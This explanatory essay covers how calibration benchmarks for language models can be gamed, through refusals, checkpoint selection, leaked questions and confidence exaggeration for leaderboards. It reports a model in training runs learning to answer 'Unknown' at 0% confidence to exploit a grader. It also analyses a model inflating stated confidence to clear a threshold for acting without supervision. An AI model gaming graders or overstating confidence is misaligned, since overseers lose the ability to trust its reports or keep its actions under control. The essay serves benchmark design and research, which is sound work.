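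The LifeEval test was written to study difficulty by itself. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true probability. At the hardest setting, one year either way, the models stated a probability of 34% on average, while the true probability was about 10%. The models varied greatly in how well they adjusted to difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grows as questions get harder, on a scale where 1 means roughly that confidence does not change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053.

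A model trained on a proper reward can still be miscalibrated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Damani and colleagues' method on mathematics and other reasoning tasks. The trained model was underconfident on MATH-500, but on three harder benchmarks its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 23, 29 and 52 percentage points.

The remedy has to come from the design of the test. The designer could mix easy and hard questions in proportions that developers don't know. Suppose a model gets 80% right on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones. If its developer can't predict the mix and expects equal numbers on average, the best single confidence is 55%, and the excess for users with easy questions is 0.06 instead of 0.25. But if the benchmark publishes an accuracy of 45% for this model, the developer can work out that 30% of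 the questions were easy. The designer would then have to change the mix every round, and average scores from different rounds would no longer be comparable.

It seems better to score several populations of questions and publish the calibration error for each. In the same example, a model that states one confidence for everything has an excess of at least 0.0625 on the easy or the hard questions, while a model that states 80% on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones has no excess on either. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test that benchmark designers could borrow. It fits a confidence adjustment on each of four question sets and evaluates it on the other three without refitting.

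A model should state low confidence on a hard benchmark question, such as 30%, if it can tell that the question is of a kind it usually gets wrong. This harms nobody if the model still states 80% on the easier questions its users ask. The harmful adjustments are those that apply to every question alike. Scoring the model on separate populations of questions reveals them only if one population resembles what users ask, and collecting such questions and checking the answers is expensive.

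### Refusing to answer

*ConfidenceBench* scores refusals and unreadable replies as random guesses at 25% confidence, so each has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. ffrench-Constant and colleagues chose this over excluding such replies because exclusion would make a model that refused mostly on difficult questions look better calibrated than it was.

A developer can improve a model's Brier score by having it refuse hard questions, if the benchmark ignores refusals. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 60% chance on the rest, and reports both probabilities accurately. Its Brier score is 0.144. If it refuses the harder half, its score improves to 0.048.

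But a developer can exploit the 25% rule too. A calibrated answer with a chance p of being right has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is worse than the 0.1875 for refusing whenever p is between 25% and 75%. For example, a model that is 60% sure of an answer and reports 60% has an expected score of 0.24, so it would do better to refuse. The table compares four possible rules for a test with four options.

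| Treatment of a refusal | Expected Brier score | When refusing helps a calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer at 0% confidence | 0 | Whenever it isn't certain |
| A random answer at 25% | 0.1875 | When its chance is between 25% and 75% |
| Any answer at 50% | 0.25 | Never |
| Left out of the average | None | When the question would worsen its average |

In some of Tan and colleagues' training runs, the model learned to exploit the most lenient rule in this table. By the end of those runs, it was replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which their grader counted as a wrong answer with perfectly accurate confidence.

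There is no sign that any company exploited the 25% rule. The refusals came mostly from OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 family, and copyright explains many of them. The possible gain was also small. GPT-5 Nano refused most often, 18.7% of the time. Even if it would otherwise have had a 50% chance of being right on each of those questions and reported 50% confidence, refusing improved its overall score by only about 0.012.

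Changing the scoring rule can close this gap. Recording refusals at 50% removes the incentive, since no calibrated answer has an expected Brier score above 0.25. This is harsh on a model that refuses for legal reasons and would have known the answer, so the refusal rate should appear next to the score. Subtracting the Brier score from accuracy also works, even if refusals stay at 25%. A refusal then earns 0.25 − 0.1875 = 0.0625 on average. An honest attempt with probability p of being correct earns p² on average, which is at least 0.0625 because the likeliest of four options always has at least a 25% chance.

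The benchmark's designer still has to decide, before any model is tested, what counts as a refusal. If a question can't be answered from the information given, "not enough information" might be the correct answer, which deserves 100% confidence, or it might be a failure to answer. Tan and colleagues leave open which interpretation models should be trained to adopt.

### Submitting the luckiest version

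A developer can report a better score without improving the model by testing several checkpoints and choosing the one that scores best. Suppose twenty checkpoints each have a true Brier score of 0.15, and the score on a 200-question test has a standard error of 0.014. The lowest of twenty independent measurements is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true score, so the chosen checkpoint will score about 0.124 on the test.

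Twenty checkpoints of one model usually do badly on the same questions, so their errors aren't independent. A developer gains nothing from the shared part of the error by choosing among them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the gain from choosing is 45% of what it would be with independent errors.

| Checkpoints tested | Apparent score of the best, independent errors | Apparent score of the best, correlation 0.8 |
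|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 0.134 | 0.143 |
| 20 | 0.124 | 0.138 |
| 100 | 0.115 | 0.134 |

Real checkpoints also differ in quality, so some of the gain from selection is genuine. If their true scores vary as much as the measurement errors do, and the two are independent, the best-scoring of twenty checkpoints will appear to score 0.113, but its true score will be about 0.132. Half of the apparent improvement would remain on new questions.

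*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a small experiment on Chatbot Arena that isolates the effect of luck on a model's score. Two identical copies of one model, submitted under different names, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Meta tested 27 private variants there in the month before it released Llama 4.

A leaderboard produces the same bias even if every company submits a single model, because the model in first place is likely to have been lucky. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate the size of this *winner's curse* on 14 benchmarks of other abilities. They repeatedly draw a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks, rank the models on it, and record how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark. They then scale the average excess to the full number of tasks. By this estimate, the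 top scores were inflated by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and the two largest figures were for benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task software engineering test, the inflation was 0.9 points. The record there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

The bias comes from chance in the choice of questions, so keeping the questions secret doesn't remove it. Halving the bias takes four times as many questions. A benchmark like the one above would need about 5,600 questions to reduce the bias from picking the best of twenty independent checkpoints to 0.005.

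Held-out questions are more efficient. The developer or the organizer picks the best checkpoint on one set of questions and publishes its score on another. Xu and colleagues used this method to check their correction. When they ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks, the winner's score there differed from its score on the other half by an average of 2.38 points, and their correction reduced this to 0.73. Splitting 200 questions in two raises the standard error from 0.014 to 0.020 on each half. The second half also works only once, because a developer who sees the result, changes the model and tries again is selecting on that half too.

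Xu and colleagues' correction doesn't cover versions that a company tested but never published, and they list selective reporting as a separate source of bias. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that organizers publish the score of every submitted version, prohibit companies from withdrawing scores, and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. These remedies are all part of the test's design. Changing the scoring rule could make the noise somewhat larger or smaller, but the best of twenty noisy scores would still overstate performance.

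### Leaked questions

Leaked answers are a worse problem than luck because they don't average out. If a model has memorized an answer, it can state 100% confidence and be right, for a Brier score of zero. Memorizing about 35 of 200 average questions would improve a score of 0.15 by as much as choosing the luckiest of twenty independent checkpoints. A proper score should reward that confidence, because it would be perfectly accurate on those questions, but the score wouldn't measure how well the model does on questions it hadn't seen.

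*ConfidenceBench* keeps its questions private for this reason, which also means outsiders can't check them. But the companies could still see the questions, because ffrench-Constant and colleagues sent every one to the companies' servers three times per model, without the answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that a company hosting its own model on Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt the model receives there. A company that kept the prompts from a confidence benchmark could look up most of the answers.

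Training on material similar to a test can help a great deal, even without the exact answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions of the same kind, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

The only dependable protection is new questions, written after the developer has finalized the model. These would be easy to write for some of *ConfidenceBench*'s categories. A computer can put new numbers into an arithmetic problem, and a question about a street kiosk whose color nobody has recorded can be changed to ask about another such kiosk. However, new questions may be slightly harder or easier than the old ones. The score of a calibrated model that always states its accuracy as its confidence rises from 0.1875 to 0.21 if that accuracy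 falls from 75% to 70%. The organizers would have to retest some older models on the new questions to tell a worse model from a harder test.

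## What changes when developers want first place rather than a low average score?

A proper score discourages overconfidence in developers who want the best expected score. But some developers may care more about where their model ranks, because publicity and sales can go mainly to the winner. To finish first, a model only has to beat the other entries on one test, and the level of confidence that gives it the best chance of winning can differ from the level that gives it the best expected score.

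In the simplest case, two forecasters both believe an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the one with the lower Brier score wins a prize. If both report 60%, they tie, and a coin toss gives each a 50% chance of winning. If one reports 61% instead, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time, while their expected Brier score worsens only from 0.2400 to 0.2401.

The rival can respond with 62%, and the reports keep rising until both forecasters say 100%. Neither then gains by reporting less, because the lower report would win only if the event didn't happen, which is 40% of the time. Each forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.40, and their reports show only that they think the event is more likely than not. The Brier score is still proper, since reporting 60% gives the best expected score. But the contest is not incentive compatible, because the prize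 depends only on whose score is lower.

With more contestants, the best forecaster may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a 50% chance, for which Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice never wins, even though her expected Brier score is 0.25 and the others' are each 0.41. She would win half the time if she reported 0% or 100%.

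### Forecasters who want to win

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied forecasters who receive a proper score plus a bonus for beating a rival. Such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward 0 or 1, which can make even well-calibrated people look overconfident. A reader who knows how much they exaggerate can correct for it.

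A small exaggeration adds very little to the excess Brier score, because the excess is the square of the error. In the two-forecaster example, even the slightest exaggeration raises the chance of winning by the full 10 percentage points, so any bonus for first place makes it worthwhile. If a forecaster is unsure what the rival will report, the chance of winning rises more gradually with exaggeration, and a small bonus leads to a small exaggeration.

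Some real contestants behave this way. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 Kaggle contest to predict US college basketball games. Landgraf modeled both the games and the forecasts competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, estimated how much a perfect forecaster could gain by distorting its forecasts, using a simulated tournament with 30 other participants and five questions. When it forecast honestly, it finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not far above the 9.7% expected if all 31 were equally good. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These last two figures come from the best of many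 distortions tried, so they probably overstate the gain a little. With about ten questions, the benefit of distorting a single forecast mostly disappeared.

Sempere and Lawsen also found that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged scores over time in a way that made the Brier score improper. If an event happened early, the question closed, and the first few forecasts counted for the whole score. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks of a year and can't happen later. A forecaster would get the best expected score by reporting 74% during those two weeks. Good Judgment told them that it had pointed out this flaw during an earlier US government tournament, but that the other participants had voted not to correct it.

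### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can be strictly truthful if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can hold infinitely many different beliefs. Some pairs of reports must therefore lead to the same result whatever the outcomes, so a forecaster who believes one of them has no reason to report it rather than the other.

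Their solution is to choose the winner by lottery. With n forecasters and one event, each forecaster's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (average Brier score of the others − own Brier score).

In the two-forecaster example, honest reports give each person a 50% chance of winning. A forecaster who reports 61% instead lowers their expected chance to 49.995%. The chance of winning now falls linearly as a forecaster's own Brier score rises, and no forecaster can change the others' scores, so the report with the best expected score also gives the best chance of winning. The method needs a score with an upper limit, which rules out the logarithmic score.

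The lottery is truthful, but it often picks the wrong winner, because with n contestants nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, however good they are. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version for contests with many events. It holds a lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most, and it can also rank all the contestants. This version is truthful if contestants think that learning about one event would not change their forecasts for the others. If the events really are independent, the most accurate forecaster will almost certainly win when there are enough events.

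Under the original analysis, a contest with 100 forecasters needed on the order of a million events to find one whose average excess Brier score was within 0.1 of the best. Frongillo and colleagues showed that the number of events needed grows roughly in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of forecasters, instead of n² log n. They also analyzed a rule under which each forecaster's chance of winning grows exponentially with their total score. That rule is only approximately truthful, but the number of events it needs grows with log n.

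When there are few contestants, the constants matter more than the growth rates. With 15 contestants, the formulas guarantee with 95% probability that the winner is within 0.1 of the best after about 49,000 events for the separate lotteries and 128,000 for the exponential rule. These are worst-case guarantees, so fewer events may often be enough.

But 200 questions would be far too few for a table like that of *ConfidenceBench* to be useful for choosing a model. Given the published scores, Claude Opus 4.6, which came first, would win about 14 of the 200 lotteries on average, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which came last, would win about 11. Gemini would win more lotteries than Claude roughly one time in five.

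### Do more questions make contestants honest?

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding more questions to a contest does not generally remove the advantage of dishonest forecasts. Many people assume that it does, and the mathematician David Aldous wrote in 2019 that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest.'"

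In their counterexample, one forecaster knows which outcome of each event has a 90% chance, while the others know nothing and always report 50%. The informed forecaster can honestly report 90%, but then wins only if more than 70% of the likelier outcomes happen. Reporting 70% instead lowers that threshold to 60%, which gives up some expected accuracy for a better chance of finishing first. Monroe and colleagues prove that, for any number of events from 32 up, reporting 70% gives a better chance of winning than any nearly honest strategy if the others are nearly honest too.

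However, the gain from hedging quickly becomes tiny as the number of events grows. If the others always report 50%, the informed forecaster wins a nine-event contest 94.7% of the time by being honest and 99.2% of the time by hedging. With 32 events, the figures are 99.92% and over 99.999%. Hedging also adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score, so an informed forecaster who cares even slightly about accuracy would be honest in a long contest.

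Monroe and colleagues also prove that two closely matched forecasters will report almost honestly if each is sufficiently uncertain about the other's reports and about who will win. The proven limit on how much they distort their reports shrinks with the fourth root of the number of events, so halving it takes 16 times as many events. But adding events also tends to reveal which forecaster is better, and the theorem stops applying once one is clearly ahead.

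For contests with more forecasters, they offer only conjectures. They expect several good forecasters to exaggerate, because each has to beat the highest score among the others. They also conjecture that the best forecaster would still usually win, so a contest might identify the best forecaster while collecting distorted probabilities.

### Rewards for stating high confidence

A prize for first place is one of many rewards that can conflict with a proper score. Users may prefer answers that sound sure, or a company may let a model act without supervision if its stated confidence is high enough. Suppose a bonus b·g(p) depends on the stated confidence p. Apart from a constant, the expected reward is then

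−(p − q)² + b·g(p),

where q is the true probability. If the bonus changes smoothly, the best report satisfies p = q + (b/2)·g′(p), as long as this is below 100%. With a bonus of 0.1 × p, for example, the best report is always 5 percentage points too high. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* proves that any bonus that varies with the report destroys strict properness.

Permission to act usually depends on a threshold. Suppose a model may act alone if it reports at least a 90% probability of success, and that permission is worth as much to it as a 0.01 reduction in expected Brier score. Reporting 90% when the true probability is 85% raises the expected score by only 0.0025, so the model gains overall by exaggerating, as it does for every true probability between 80% and 90%. A supervisor who wants to approve everything above 80% could therefore set the threshold at 90% and make the right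 decisions from inflated reports. This works only if the supervisor knows the value of permission and that value is the same for every task. If permission is worth more than 0.04, even a threshold of 100% would let through some tasks below 80%.

The argument assumes that some of the model's best answers fall short of the threshold and that the supervisor can't tell which ones. It also assumes that calibration means stating the right probability for each task. The conflict can disappear under the weaker definition used by the ECE. A model that is right 95% of the time on half its tasks and 85% on the rest can state 90% on every task. Its ECE is then zero, and all its answers clear the threshold.

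Training might also fail to find the most rewarding report. With a sharp threshold, raising confidence slightly without reaching the threshold only makes the score worse. A model that starts out honest may therefore stay honest if training explores only small changes.

In an experiment in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, a program chose one of 32 answers from Qwen2.5-7B for each of 100 tasks. It compared the answers by the Brier score of their confidence, with a bonus for confidence that reached a threshold. With the largest bonus, the chosen answers had a Brier score 41% worse than with no bonus. At a threshold of 70%, about two thirds of the confidences chosen for harder tasks fell between 70% and 80%, compared with about a fifth without selection.

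The model played no part in the selection, so the experiment doesn't show that it exaggerated to gain permission. The researchers also computed its confidence from the probabilities of the words it wrote, after an attempt to use stated confidences failed. The experiment is closer to a developer choosing versions by a score plus a bonus. It suggests that such a developer would get inflated confidences even if no version had been trained to produce them.

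One remedy is to have a second system report the confidence and to reward it only for accuracy. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the second system has to know as much about the task as the first.

### From forecasting contests to model leaderboards

Contestants in these theories choose a probability for each event. A developer can't do that when the questions are secret, but it can make a model more or less confident in general. Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right on average and always states 80%, so its expected Brier score is 0.16. The score to beat on a 200-question leaderboard is 0.120.

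A model has the best chance of reaching a target score when its stated confidence equals the accuracy at which a calibrated model would just reach that target. Here the target is 0.120, so the best confidence is 86%, because 0.86 × 0.14 is 0.120. Stating 86% instead of 80% lets the model win with 27 wrong answers rather than 26, which raises its chance of first place from 0.6% to 1.1%. Entering a second version with independent errors would help about as much, without exaggerating confidence.

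Exaggeration is even less useful when models differ greatly in ability. If the score to beat were 0.05, the developer should have the model state about 95%, but the model would still win less than once in a million attempts. A developer with a large lead would gain almost nothing from hedging. The temptation to exaggerate is probably strongest for developers whose models have similar scores, because slightly better luck can change who comes first.

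Having few entrants reduces the problem, since there are fewer lucky rivals to beat. But a public leaderboard shows each new entrant the exact score it needs, which contestants in a closed tournament have to guess. Monroe and colleagues suggest revealing less on leaderboards for this reason. Benchmark organizers could do so by collecting every submission for a round before publishing any scores.

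The theorems establish what a contestant who cares only about winning should do under particular conditions, but they don't show that AI laboratories behave this way. Landgraf's entry shows that one person did, and there is evidence that companies tune models to benchmarks of answer quality. It is still a conjecture that a company would distort a model's confidence to win a calibration leaderboard. This is plausible if first place brings enough publicity, but the examples above suggest that on a test with hundreds of questions, better answers would usually help much more than distorted confidence.

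### Intervals and ties

Organizers could make first place less valuable by treating close scores as ties. In the two-forecaster example, suppose a forecaster must lead by more than 0.05 to win outright. To win when the event happens, a forecaster would then have to report about 67% rather than 61%. That worsens their expected score by 0.0049 instead of 0.0001, which might deter someone who cares about accuracy as well as the prize.

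Suppose every model within 0.04 of the best score on the 200-question leaderboard shares first place. The target for the model that is right 80% of the time becomes 0.16, and reporting its honest 80% confidence gives it the best chance of meeting that target. But a more accurate model could improve its chance of sharing first place by slightly understating its confidence, and a less accurate one by overstating it. No margin would make honest confidence the best choice for every model.

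Margins based on each model's statistical uncertainty can also reward exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration makes a model's score vary more from question to question, which widens its interval. If organizers declare a tie whenever two intervals overlap, exaggeration can improve the chance of a tie for a model slightly behind the leader. Organizers can avoid this by announcing a fixed margin in advance.

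Publishing intervals would still help readers see that many differences in rank are too small to matter. If publicity then grew in proportion to improvements in score, developers would again do best by seeking the best expected score. But organizers can't force journalists or customers to respond this way. Sempere and Lawsen point out that the prestige of being ranked first can outweigh even a well-designed lottery prize. They suggest keeping winners anonymous, but a company that enters a leaderboard for publicity would have little reason to accept that.
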